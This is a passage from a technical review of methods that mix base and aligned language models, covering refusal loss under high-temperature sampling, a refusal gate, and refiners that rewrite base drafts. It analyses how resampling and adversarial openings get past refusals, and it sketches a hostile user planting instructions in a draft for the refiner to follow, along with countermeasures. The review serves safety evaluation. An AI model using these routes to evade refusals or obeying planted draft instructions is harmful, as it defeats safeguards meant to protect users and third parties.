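The fraction captures what alignment changed in the small model, and the formula applies that change to the large one. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small aligned model recognizes that the answer should be a place but doesn't know which. The large base model has the facts but might give his year of birth instead. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

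| Answer | Large base | Small base | Small aligned | Emulated fine-tuning | Average of large base and small aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 60% | 60% | 2% | 2% | 31% |
| Paris (correct) | 35% | 20% | 49% | 86% | 42% |
| Another city | 5% | 20% | 49% | 12% | 27% |

Emulated fine-tuning makes the right answer much more likely. Plain averaging does worse than the small aligned model alone, even though the large base model has learned the answer, because averaging also brings in the base model's tendency to misread the question. Emulated fine-tuning removes most of that tendency by dividing by the small base model's probabilities.

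Mitchell and colleagues tested the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon families on 256 prompts from a collection of everyday conversations and 256 from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. They sampled at a temperature of 1, and GPT-4 scored factual errors and helpfulness separately. On average, combining a large base model with small-scale alignment achieved nearly 70% of the factuality gain that a large aligned model had over a small one. Combining a small base model with large-scale alignment mostly improved helpfulness.

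These gains don't extend to methods like BACo, which pair two models of the same size. If the formula uses the same base model for both the large and small ones, the two terms cancel and only the aligned model remains. The improvement therefore comes from the larger model's extra knowledge, not from base-model text itself.

The combined Llama-2 system still made 0.300 factual errors per prompt. Mitchell and colleagues tried to reduce this by preventing the two base models from changing the probability of tokens to which the small aligned model gave a low probability. A mild version of this filter lowered the figure to 0.289, but two stricter versions raised it to about 0.35, possibly because the correct fact was sometimes among those low-probability tokens.

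The scores also depend on GPT-4's ability to check facts. On 100 answers, GPT-4 and human raters agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained any error. The researchers then checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. This suggests that GPT-4 checks facts better than hurried human raters, but both could have missed the same errors.

Mitchell and colleagues tested harmlessness in a separate experiment. They trained one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then blended the changes from training in different proportions. Adding a 70B base model gave more helpful answers for the same share of harmful ones. This is encouraging, but the models differed from those in the factuality test, so the results don't show that one mixture would be both more accurate and safer. The formula also applies the full effect of safety training at every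 token, which BACo does not.

### Which uses bear the cost

The cost is clearest for factual answers. Suppose someone asks BACo for the year of an obscure treaty. The base model gives one year a probability of 25% and fifteen others 5% each. With the threshold γ at 0.3, the router would let the base model write the year. If the model is calibrated, the top year is right 25% of the time, but a sampled year is right only

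0.25² + 15 × 0.05² = 0.10

or 10% of the time. Taking the base model's top choice at such points would help, and abstaining would often be better still. Variety has one benefit here, because ten different years in ten answers would warn the user that the model doesn't know. A user who asks once gets no such warning.

A few words can decide whether an answer is true, so a base model that writes only a small share of an answer could still cause many of its errors. Mitchell and colleagues compared their combined system with the small aligned model and found that the predictions were similar for most tokens and very different for a few. In an answer about the calories in a cup of cauliflower, one of the differences was in the number of calories.

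Summaries carry a similar risk, though the source text gives both models the correct details. In InstructGPT's figures, the base model invented information in 41% of outputs and the tuned model in 21%. If each output contained ten statements that could independently go wrong, those rates would correspond to about 5% and 2% per statement. If the base model wrote a random fifth of the statements, about 25% of the mixed outputs would then contain an invention. The real figure could be higher if the router favored the base model where it was uncertain, or lower with newer models. People who want several versions of a summary usually want different wording or emphasis, not different facts, so taking this risk would gain them little.

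Invented details are mostly harmless in fiction, where the model is supposed to make things up, though a historical novel or a story about a real person can still mislead. A developer could limit base-model text to requests for fiction. Lin, Gao and colleagues had a model sort requests by whether they needed facts, separating a history of coffee from a story about a pig who goes to the moon. They used the labels for training, but a router could use the same labels to switch the base model off when a request needs facts.

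Some requests, such as those for ten novels to read or ten charities to support, need both variety and accuracy. A router might misclassify them as brainstorming, but every item has to exist. Diversity scores that only count distinct answers would make invented items harder to notice, since an invented novel counts as much as a real one.

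## Refusals lost to high-temperature sampling in a single aligned model

Raising an aligned model's temperature also makes its answers more varied, without a base model. Wang and colleagues used this as a comparison when they tested BACo. To judge how mixed decoding affects safety, we need to know how many refusals an aligned model loses from a higher temperature alone. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this for seven models in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. At a temperature of 2, the models kept about 92% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token). Adding a check before sampling, which takes little compute, raised this to about 98%, but the check can only preserve refusals that the model would have given anyway.

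### How temperature weakens a refusal

Suppose again that an aligned model refuses a request with probability 0.95. Sampling at a temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root, then rescales them to sum to 1. The square roots are about 0.975 for refusing and 0.224 for complying, so the refusal probability falls to 0.81. In the earlier example, an even arithmetic average with a base model that refused 10% of the time lowered it much further, to 0.53.

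Temperature and model averaging are closely related. Raising the temperature is equivalent to taking a geometric average of the aligned model and an imaginary model *U* that gives every token the same probability:

P_T(v) ∝ P_aligned(v)^(1/T) × U(v)^(1 − 1/T)

At a temperature of 2, the aligned model and *U* have equal weight. Because *U* gives every token the same probability, it can narrow the gap between two tokens but can't change which is more likely. A real base model can reverse the order if it strongly favors complying. This suggests that sampling at a temperature of 2 should lose fewer refusals than an even mix with a base model.

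A weakness of the argument is that a vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens. A high temperature makes each unlikely token only slightly more probable, but together they can be picked often enough to turn the text into gibberish. Most programs therefore truncate, dropping the least likely tokens before picking from the rest.

### Seven models at three temperatures

Howard and colleagues tested three Qwen models, three Gemma 4 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,650 prompts: 200 from JailbreakBench, 450 from XSTest and 2,000 from WildJailbreak. About half of the prompts should be refused, and the rest are harmless. The WildJailbreak prompts were plainly worded, unlike the disguised ones on which AlignBeam did badly.

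The researchers first used greedy decoding to find which prompts each model refused. They then drew ten answers to each prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. A majority vote of three classifiers determined whether each answer was a refusal, and a separate detector flagged garbled text. A refusal counted as preserved only if the sampled answer was also a coherent refusal.

At a temperature of 2, the models preserved 91.9% of their refusals on average. The worst result was 84.0%, for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak, and the best was 97.9%, for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench. The losses look larger when we count prompts instead of answers. The table gives the share of refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers. The last column adds a check that Howard and colleagues developed and call a gate.

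| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 2, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

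At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, six of the seven models answered 6.8% or more of these prompts at least once in ten tries. Much of the loss therefore comes from sampling repeatedly, and the higher temperature adds to it.

Comparisons between models are less reliable because each had its own truncation rule. With its default rule, Llama produced garbled text in 99.97% of answers at a temperature of 2, so the researchers used a stricter rule for it. A developer who raised the temperature without adjusting the truncation could get quite different results.

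Losing some of the refusals did no harm, because the prompts were harmless. But the panel may have missed some losses. When three of the researchers labelled 50 answers, the panel agreed with their majority on 45. In all five disagreements, the panel labelled the answer a refusal and most of the researchers did not.

Howard and colleagues also sampled answers to prompts for which the greedy answer was neither a refusal nor harmful. At a temperature of 2, 0.7% to 1.4% of these sampled answers were harmful, depending on the model. The studies of Nudging, AlignBeam and BACo have no equivalent figure.

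High temperatures changed how the models refused much more than whether they refused. On harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, the share of answers with a stock refusal opening fell from 72.5% at a temperature of 1 to 47.3% at 2, but the share of refusals in any wording fell only from 95.6% to 92.5%. A test that searched for stock phrases would have greatly overstated the drop in refusals. In the two-model experiments, Feng and colleagues scored CocoNot with a text pattern, and Chawla and colleagues counted stock phrases. Mixing in a base model probably varies the wording of refusals too, so those scores may exaggerate the losses.

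Even so, averaging predictions seems to weaken refusals far more than high temperature does. Feng and colleagues' logit merge lost more than two thirds of the aligned model's CocoNot score. The prompts and scoring differ, and some of the merge's output was probably malformed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. BACo can't be compared in this way without a refusal test. A fair comparison would tune BACo and a model sampled at high temperature with truncation to the same diversity, then give both the same harmful prompts. Howard and colleagues' main measures don't include diversity, so we can't tell from their results how much diversity the model gained as it refused less.

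### Why ten samples lose fewer refusals than the average predicts

If each answer to a prompt has a probability *p* of losing the refusal, and the answers are independent, the probability of at least one loss in *N* answers is

1 − (1 − p)^N

At a temperature of 2, the models lost 8.1% of their refusals on average. If every prompt had that same risk, about 57% of prompts (1 − 0.919¹⁰) would lose their refusal in at least one of ten answers. The measured shares in the table average about 23%.

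Some of the difference arises because the 8.1% includes garbled answers, while the table counts only coherent ones. But this explains little of the difference for Qwen2.5-7B. At a temperature of 2, 6.2% of its answers to harmful prompts were coherent non-refusals and 1.2% were garbled or impossible to classify. Putting 6.2% into the formula gives 47%, still far above the 25.1% in the table.

The rest of the difference comes from clustering, because some prompts are much riskier than others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the formula for a single prompt and then average it over prompts with different risks:

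share of prompts with a loss = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^N

where pᵢ is the risk for prompt *i*. Suppose a model never loses its refusal on 80% of prompts and loses it 40.5% of the time on the other 20%. The average loss is still 8.1%, but ten answers now include a loss for only about 20% of prompts. Fifty answers hardly change this figure, whereas with equal risks they would bring it to 98.5%.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found this kind of clustering in four aligned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. He gave each model 876 plainly worded harmful requests and drew 20 answers to each request, five at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. At least one answer complied in only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. In half of those 454, a user would need about two tries or fewer, on average, to get a compliant answer. The share of requests on which a model's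 decision varied between answers rose from 7.8% at a temperature of 0 to 19.4% at 1. Some of the variation at 0 came from hardware rounding and inconsistent judging of the answers.

The unstable requests were often borderline ones. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers fell into the same category. He found that 89.3% of requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. If the same is true of Howard and colleagues' prompts, many of the lost refusals would be to requests where refusing matters less. Larsen also found that full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, perhaps because the answers were less coherent. His results show that raising the temperature makes a model's decisions less consistent, but not that it always makes the model less safe.

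Clustering limits how many refusals can be lost across ten samples, but prompts that look stable can still fail. A prompt with a one in 100,000 risk of failure would almost certainly pass a ten-sample test, but would almost certainly fail at least once in a million attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make this point about public deployment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and offer a way to predict such failures from smaller tests. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 answers for each combination of model, prompt and temperature. Its estimated failure rates were near zero after a few samples and settled at higher values after a moderate number.

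Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) found in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* that rare unsafe answers appear more often as samples grow in number and diversity. Testing mixed decoding with only one answer per prompt would therefore miss much of its risk.

### A gate that looks for a refusal before sampling

The simplest way to protect refusals is to generate a full greedy answer first, return it if it is a refusal, and otherwise discard it and sample. This works, but it almost doubles the waiting time. Howard and colleagues' method, refusal-gated decoding, usually needs only a few greedy tokens because aligned models tend to refuse from the first words. It works as follows:

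1. The model starts a greedy answer to the prompt. This is the probe.
2. After each of the first three tokens, the program compares the probe with a list of known refusal openings. The probe matches if it could still become one of them, as "I" could become "I cannot", or if it already begins with one.
3. If the probe stops matching, the program discards it and samples an ordinary high-temperature answer to the original prompt.
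4. If the probe still matches after three tokens, the model continues it greedily, up to 128 tokens in total.
5. If the probe stops matching during this continuation, the program discards it and samples as in step 3. If the probe still matches when it ends or reaches the limit, the program returns it as the refusal.

The list combines common refusal phrases with openings learned from each model's own answers. The researchers kept a learned opening only if at least 98% of the training answers that began with it were refusals.

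The program never builds on a discarded probe, so any answer it samples comes from exactly the same probabilities as it would without the gate. Nudging and AlignBeam, by contrast, let the aligned model influence the finished text.

With the gate, the models preserved 98.3% of their refusals at a temperature of 2, about the same as with a full greedy answer. The typical waiting time for prompts the model answered rose by only 2.2% to 4.3%. On every dataset, the gate left at least 98.1% of those prompts to ordinary sampling. Classifiers that judged the prompt preserved about as many refusals, but they sent many more answerable prompts to greedy decoding, which would have removed the variety in those answers.

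Many of the refusals that the gate missed opened with a deflection ("I'm here to provide factual information") or an objection to the request. Others were explicit refusals in words that weren't on the list. In only 4.3%, the model began as if it would comply and refused later.

When the gate misses a refusal, the refusal isn't necessarily lost, because the model may still refuse when it samples. The gate missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, but only about a fifth of the answers sampled after a miss were non-refusals, so the model lost 4.3% of its refusals overall. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gate missed just 2.5% of refusals, but about 40% of the answers sampled after a miss were non-refusals.

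A variant of the gate uses a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt and predicts whether the greedy answer will be a refusal. These predictions were very good. When the classifier is confident, the program skips the comparison with the list. This cut the added waiting time to 0.5% or less and recovered some refusals with unusual wording. But for six of the seven models, the researchers computed the activity in advance, so those timings exclude the work of reading it.

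### Requests that greedy decoding already answers

The gate preserves only refusals the model would have given under greedy decoding. If an adversarial prompt gets the model to begin "Sure, here is", the probe doesn't match any refusal opening, and the program samples at high temperature as it would for a harmless request. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the gate adds no protection here.

Even on plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 73.7% under greedy decoding, 71.9% at a temperature of 2, and 75.7% at that temperature with the gate. Raising the temperature lowered the refusal rate by less than two percentage points, but in each setting the model didn't refuse about a quarter of the prompts. Some of those answers may have been harmless, but the gate can't detect whether they were.

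The gate also preserves mistaken refusals. On harmless JailbreakBench prompts, Gemma-4-E4B gave a coherent answer 76.6% of the time at a temperature of 2 and 68.5% of the time with the gate. Ordinary sampling sometimes avoids an unnecessary refusal. The gate returns the same refusal every time, so someone who asks for ten versions of a dark but harmless story might get ten identical refusals.

Reasoning models may need a different design. Howard and colleagues turned reasoning off in the models that offer it. If a model reasons before it answers, three tokens might not be enough to show whether it will refuse, so the program would have to run the probe on the final answer or use the model's internal activity.

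### A gate in front of mixed decoding

A developer could put the same gate in front of BACo or another mixing method. The aligned model would write the probe alone, and if it refused, the user would get that refusal. Otherwise, the program would discard the probe and start mixing from the original prompt. Howard and colleagues tested the gate only with single aligned models, and nobody appears to have tried it with mixed decoding.

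The idea is promising because it addresses BACo's most likely weak point, the opening of the answer. With a gate, the decision whether to refuse would come before the base model had any influence. The program could also exempt these refusals from the resampling that Wang and colleagues suggest for very short answers. The extra computation should be small, since mixed decoding already runs the aligned model.

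The protection would probably be weaker than in the single-model tests, though. When the gate misses a refusal in those tests, the aligned model usually refuses anyway during sampling, which a mixed system might not do. If it answered 60% of the prompts whose refusals the gate missed, Qwen2.5-7B's total refusal loss would be about 12% instead of 4.3%.

The gate also does nothing once the aligned model has agreed to answer. Only 0.7% to 1.4% of answers were harmful on prompts that the model handled safely under greedy decoding, but those answers came from an aligned model. A base model could raise that rate by adding an insult to a story or a dangerous detail to a chemistry answer. Testing a gated mixture would therefore require judging full answers to harmless prompts as well as counting refusals, and the test should include disguised requests.

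### Whether safety and variety conflict

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that the value of varied output depends on the task. Creative work benefits from different answers, while safety requires a model to behave the same way however people phrase a request. Dhingra argues that training for one goal can damage the other, and cites work that blames alignment for making creative output more alike. The paper is conceptual and reports no new experiments.

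The gate's results suggest that the conflict is smaller than this when a program generates text. Much of it arises because one temperature applies to every prompt, so a developer who lowers it to protect refusals also makes stories duller. The gate avoids this by treating prompts separately. It preserved nearly all refusals and left nearly all other prompts to ordinary sampling.

A model can also vary the wording of its refusals without becoming less safe, as long as it still refuses. At a temperature of 2, Qwen2.5-7B worded its refusals in many more ways but refused almost as often.

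Variety and safety still conflict when one answer needs both. Dhingra's example is a question about managing severe chronic pain. A good answer offers a range of treatments but never suggests a dangerous dose. The model should answer this question, so a gate that checks for refusals would let it through. The variety and the danger would then come from the same sampled text.

Using the gate doesn't show whether safety training has to reduce variety, because the gate only controls how a program samples from a finished model. If training has already made the model's stories alike, the gate protects its refusals but doesn't restore the variety.

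## Base-model drafts rewritten by an aligned model

A base model writes a draft, and an aligned model, called the refiner, rewrites it into the final text. The draft supplies variety that the aligned model lost in training, which a refusal gate can't restore. When researchers used this method to produce training data, it usually kept much of the drafts' variety and fixed many of their faults. There is less evidence on harm. One refiner tested on harmful requests made answers less harmful overall, but the results don't include the share of answers that remained unsafe.

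### From three examples to a thousand

Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025), in *BARE*, used rewriting to make training examples for smaller models. In one task, they had three school math problems in the style of GSM8K and wanted 1,000 more, with solutions. Their method has two steps:

1. The program gives a base model a short description of the task, the three examples and a marker that opens a fourth. The base model continues the pattern with a new problem and solution.
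2. An aligned model receives this draft with instructions to correct errors, remove ambiguity and match the style of the examples, but not to change the theme.

In one draft, 45 students are going on a trip in buses that hold 23 each, and the question asks how many buses the school must rent. The base model's solution divides 45 by 23, gets 1, and puts the other 22 students in a school van that the question never mentions. The refiner, an aligned Llama-3.1-70B, explains that the 22 remaining students need a second bus and gives the correct answer of two. It also adds a condition to the question that the school has no van or other vehicle.

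The refiner corrected the arithmetic but still mentioned the invented van, as something the school lacks. This is harmless in a math problem, but in a biography, a refiner that adjusts the surrounding text to fit an invented detail would make the detail harder to spot.

### How much the refiner contributes

Zhu and colleagues scored each set of problems on three measures, including variety and realism. To measure variety, they converted each problem into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated the average similarity between pairs, so a lower score means more variety. To measure realism, they showed a strong model one generated problem alongside three real ones and asked it to pick out the generated one. The indistinguishability rate is how often it picked wrongly. A rate near 75%, which random guessing would produce, means the model couldn't tell the difference.

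To measure usefulness, they trained a small aligned model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on each set and tested it on 500 GSM8K problems. Except where the table lists other models, the base version of Llama-3.1-70B wrote the drafts and the aligned version rewrote them.

| Training data | Average similarity | Indistinguishability rate | Accuracy of the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | – | 21.8% |
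| Aligned model only | 0.421 | 51% | 17.8% |
| Base model only | 0.313 | 44% | 22.4% |
| Base draft, rewritten by Llama | 0.305 | 54% | 29.8% |
| Base draft, rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.302 | 64% | 35.8% |
| Aligned draft, rewritten by Llama | 0.422 | 63% | 25.4% |
| Aligned draft, rewritten by GPT-4o | 0.421 | 70% | 30.8% |

Training the small model on raw base-model text barely helped, and training it on the aligned model's text made it worse. The rewritten drafts worked much better than either. They also worked better than 1,000 real problems from GSM8K's training set, which brought the small model to 26.6%.

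The last two rows help separate the refiner's contribution from the base model's. Replacing aligned drafts with base drafts raised accuracy by 4.4 points when Llama rewrote them and by 5.0 when GPT-4o did. Rewriting the base drafts raised it by 7.4 points with Llama and 13.4 with GPT-4o. Most of the improvement therefore came from the refiner, and some of the base model's smaller contribution could be chance, since there were only 500 test problems. The paper also gives two different figures for aligned-only data, 22.4% in the table for this comparison and 17.8% in the main results.

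The advantage of base drafts also shrinks as the developer gets more examples. When Zhu and colleagues drew their examples from a larger pool of real problems, the aligned model alone caught up at around 100 examples. A developer who can collect 100 good examples may not need base-model text for this purpose.

None of the three scores measures how many rewritten solutions are correct. The indistinguishability rate also favors typical examples, because a judge may mistake an unusual real problem for a fake. It would be a poor measure of safety, since an abusive forum post can look real.

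Rewriting didn't always help. On a medical question task, GPT-4o's rewrites of the 70B model's drafts lowered the trained model's accuracy from 73% to 63%, while Llama's rewrites of the same drafts raised it to 79%. On an email spam-detection task, Llama's rewrites lowered the trained classifier's score from 0.819 to 0.771. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can be good at writing examples but bad at improving them. The medical test had only 100 questions, so the exact size of the changes in accuracy is uncertain, but the best refiner for math was clearly not the best for every task.

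### When most base drafts fail the checks

In *Think Less, Label Better*, engineers at the telecoms company Ericsson (Shi, Macdonald and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to generate questions and answers about faults in mobile networks, a field where invented details are harmful. A search program first found relevant passages in troubleshooting documents. Qwen3-14B-Base then drafted a question and answer, and the aligned Qwen3-8B rewrote the draft using three retrieved passages.

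Finally, Qwen3-8B scored every pair. A pair passed if it was answerable from the passages and fully supported by them, its answer addressed the question, and its technical terms appeared in the passages. The researchers ran the same checks on pairs from the base model alone and the aligned model alone. They then repeated the comparison on TeleQuAD, a dataset built from mobile network standards.

| Measure | Base only | Aligned only | Hybrid |
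|---|---|---|---|
| Network faults, pairs generated | 386 | 394 | 813 |
| Network faults, pairs that passed | 13 (3.4%) | 303 (76.9%) | 273 (33.6%) |
| Network faults, similarity of questions | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| TeleQuAD, pairs that passed | 21.5% | 26.8% | 49.2% |
| TeleQuAD, similarity of questions | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

On network faults, rewriting raised the pass rate about tenfold, but two thirds of the hybrid pairs still failed. One likely reason is that the refiner keeps the base model's question, and rewriting the answer can't fix a pair if the documents don't contain the answer. On TeleQuAD, the hybrid passed most often and kept all of the base model's variety by this measure. The loss in quality from starting with a base draft therefore differs a lot between two tasks in the same industry.

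A correct pair could still fail the checks if its answer was too general, because each answer had to name at least one alarm or performance counter. The comparison also favors the aligned and hybrid pairs, because Qwen3-8B wrote the final text of both and then graded it. If it made a mistake about a passage while rewriting, it could easily make the same mistake while scoring. Experts checked the 50 examples the researchers started from, but the counts in the table come from automatic scores.

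Shi and colleagues criticize BARE because it has no external source of facts and can therefore hallucinate. Their own refiner can check a draft against documents, whereas a refiner without documents can check it only against its own memory.

### A refiner trained to remove harm

Usefulness scores say little about toxic or dangerous drafts. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, tested a refiner on harmful requests. They collected answers from several open models and had GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-Chat and human annotators revise them to be more helpful, harmless and honest. Answers that already met these standards stayed as they were. The researchers then trained small models, with 2 to 13 billion parameters, to turn each original answer into its revision. The training minimizes

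−log P(revised answer | request, original answer)

averaged over the dataset. Before this, the refiner practises copying answers unchanged, which helps it learn to alter only what needs altering. Once trained, it can rewrite the output of any model, including one that a developer can reach only through a paid service.

Ji and colleagues tried Aligner on 11 models, using 700 harmful prompts from each of two collections, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. GPT-4 and human annotators judged whether the original or the rewritten answer was more harmful. The score is a net win rate:

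score = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

These are some of the results for the 7B refiner:

| Model that wrote the original answers | BeaverTails | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +47.0% | +70.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | +55.9% | +33.6% |
| GPT-4 | +25.8% | +28.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | +7.4% | +22.1% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | +2.4% | +4.1% |

Of these models, Alpaca-7B is the closest to a base model, because it had instruction tuning but no safety training. It also gained the most on HarmfulQA. The Llama-2 chat models already had safety training, so there was less to correct. This is encouraging for base-model drafts, which should also contain plenty to correct.

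However, a gain of 47% is the share of answers that improved minus the share that got worse, not the share that became safe. It could mean that 47 of every 100 answers improved and 53 stayed the same, or that 70 improved, 23 got worse and 7 stayed the same. An answer can also count as improved when it is only slightly less dangerous than a very dangerous original. GPT-4 was instructed to call as few ties as possible, which made such results more likely.

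Developers need to know the share of answers that are still harmful after rewriting:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful draft) × P(harm survives) + P(safe draft) × P(harm added)

The OLMo 3 base model gave ten times as many unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench as its Instruct version. A refiner that never made a safe draft unsafe would still have to fix nine out of ten unsafe drafts to match the Instruct model. A net win rate doesn't show what fraction of unsafe drafts a refiner fixes.

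Aligner's scores may also overstate how well it would handle base-model text. Its training data included answers from Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama-2 chat models, which also appear in the test, but none from a pure base model. A rambling draft that turns into a web form halfway through would be unlike its training data. The harmful prompts were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't measure how well Aligner holds up when a user adapts a prompt to get past it.

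Rewriting can also turn a refusal into an answer. Ji and colleagues found that GPT-4's refusals often scored poorly for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that Aligner improved them by adding information. They count this as a benefit, and the rewritten answers were less harmful overall. But a refiner that corrects a base model's clumsy refusal as if it were a bad answer could add the information the base model left out. This risk is an inference from how Aligner works, not a measured result.

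A successor, *Stream Aligner* (2025), corrects text one sentence at a time. After the first model writes a sentence, the refiner copies it if it is acceptable and rewrites it if not. The first model then continues from the corrected text. This could suit base models, since an early correction might prevent later harm. But a refiner that judges each sentence as it arrives could miss instructions that are dangerous only in combination. Both points are inferences from the design.

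### Keeping the idea can mean keeping the harm

BARE preserves the variety of the base model's drafts by instructing the refiner not to change their themes, though this keeps bad ideas as well as good ones. If the refiner could replace any draft with the kind of problem it usually writes, the results would probably become as alike as ordinary aligned output.

In BARE's coding task, the base model often repeated phrases from the three examples it was given. Its drafts had an average similarity of 0.477, compared with 0.389 for the aligned model's output. After Llama rewrote the drafts, the average was 0.481. The rewriting made the problems look more realistic but did not remove the repetition.

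The email task comes closer to a safety problem because about half of the emails were meant to be spam, and the refiner's job was to improve them. The indistinguishability rate for spam and legitimate mail combined rose from 74.5% to 82.0% after Llama's rewrites. The emails had a legitimate use, training a spam detector, but the result still suggests that an aligned model will polish deceptive text when the task looks like editing.

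Polishing could be especially risky for dangerous instructions. Chawla and colleagues found that many of a base model's answers to harmful requests counted as safe only because they were too incoherent or repetitive to be harmful. A refiner that fixed the grammar, removed the repetition and filled in missing steps could make such answers usable. It might also remove insults and threats but keep the dangerous content, so the toxicity score would improve as the answer became more harmful. Again, this is an inference from separate findings.

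One advantage of the refiner over mixed decoding is that it reads the draft as input and begins a new answer, so it can still open with a refusal. It can also see dangerous content in the draft that a disguised request didn't reveal. It is probably less likely to refuse if it is told only to improve the style than if it is also told to consider whether the draft should have been written.

### Errors that the refiner shares

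A refiner can correct a false claim only if it detects that the claim is false. Detection is easy when the draft contradicts itself, as with the buses, but harder when both models make the same factual error. Base and aligned versions of the same model seem to store facts in nearly the same way, as earlier experiments on Llama-3.1-8B showed, so they probably share many factual errors.

Suppose 40 of 100 drafts contain a false claim. In 20 of them, the claim is a random slip, which the refiner catches 90% of the time. In the other 20, it is a misconception that the refiner shares and catches only 10% of the time. After rewriting, 2 slips and 18 misconceptions remain, which is half of the original false claims. The remaining claims are also the most plausible ones, and the rewritten drafts present them in better prose.

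Aligner's results on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA are consistent with this. The 7B refiner improved the reliability of the 11 models' answers by 4.0% on average, far less than it improved their harmlessness, though the two scores aren't directly comparable. A small model has little basis for correcting factual errors in a much larger model's answers, and the refiner made GPT-4's answers slightly less reliable (−1.2%).

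Ji and colleagues also used two prompting methods to have four models revise their own answers to harmful prompts. One of them, self-critique, made Beaver-7B's answers more harmful on balance, with a net score of −11.6%. Aligner beat both methods for three of the four models, but Llama-2-13B-Chat did better with the other prompting method (+27.4%, against +19.5% with Aligner). Aligner's lead suggests that a developer can't rely on simply telling a model to check its work. It doesn't prove that models overlook their own mistakes, because Aligner had special training for the task.

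Using a refiner from another model family might help, since its errors should overlap less with the base model's. GPT-4o was a much better refiner than Llama on math, but it is also a stronger model, so the comparison can't show whether the different family helped. The way the program presents the draft may also matter. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models trust an answer less when it comes from the user, so a refiner that receives the draft in the user's message may trust it less than a model in a mixed system would. However, their experiment didn't involve rewriting.

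### Refusals and lost variety

A cautious refiner fails in the opposite way, by declining to rewrite drafts such as a violent war story or a villain's speech. The user then loses the kind of draft that an aligned model wouldn't have written. A user who asks for ten stories might get seven stories and three similar refusals. Ji and colleagues note that models can become safer "through simple rejection", so a refiner judged only on harmlessness would score well by refusing. The BARE and telecoms experiments used subjects that seldom call for a refusal, so they are a poor guide to how often a refiner would refuse to rewrite fiction.

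A refiner can also reduce variety without refusing anything, by making every draft sound like its own writing. The amount lost depends heavily on the task and the refiner. Zhu and colleagues found no loss on math problems. On emails, Llama's rewrites raised the average similarity from 0.350 to 0.406, more than halfway to the aligned model's 0.450, while GPT-4o's raised it only to 0.356. On newsgroup posts, Llama's rewrites were more varied than the 70B model's drafts, but GPT-4o's raised the similarity from 0.162 to 0.285. Aligned-only text scored 0.246, so GPT-4o's rewriting removed all the variety that the base model had added.

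Developers may be able to adjust how heavily the refiner edits. Ji and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in Aligner that controls how much it changes an answer. Strengthening or weakening this pattern moved Aligner steadily between copying the original and rewriting most of it. Less rewriting would preserve more of the draft's variety, but presumably more of its faults too. A developer could set the level for each request, with light edits for a poem and heavy ones for medical advice.

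### Instructions hidden in a draft

A refiner receives its instructions and the draft as a single text, so it could mistake part of the draft for an instruction. In BARE's prompt, the drafted question and answer appear directly under the labels "Question:" and "Answer:", followed by a few more instructions. The prompt has no instruction to ignore commands inside the draft. Beyond these details, the risk is an inference, since Zhu and colleagues were generating training data and had no hostile user to consider.

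Base models could produce such commands by accident, because web pages contain many of them. One of BACo's answers included an instruction to click for more information, and a draft could also contain "Rewrite the following paragraph" or the directions for an exam. The refiner might then carry out that task instead of editing the draft. The user would get an irrelevant answer, which is more a quality problem than a safety one.

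A hostile user could do this deliberately. For example, they might ask for a story that includes a note to its editor, and word the request so that the base model writes an instruction to leave the next section unchanged. The instruction might not appear in the user's message, so a check on that message could miss it.

Putting clear markers around the draft and telling the refiner that everything between them is text to edit should reduce the risk that it follows commands in the draft. But a base model can write imitation markers, so the program would need to remove those before adding the real ones. Showing the refiner the user's original request would also help it detect when a draft contains something the user had no ordinary reason to want. Planting commands in a few hundred harmless drafts would show how often a given refiner follows them.

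## Safety filters on the output and adversarial prompts

A developer can add a filter to any of these methods, and Wang and colleagues recommend doing so with BACo. The best filters now stop most adversarial attempts to get weapons information and rarely block ordinary users. But their developers tested them on aligned models, so it isn't clear how well they detect unsafe text that comes partly from a base model. A base model also produces more unsafe drafts, so more would get past the same filter.

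### What a filter reads

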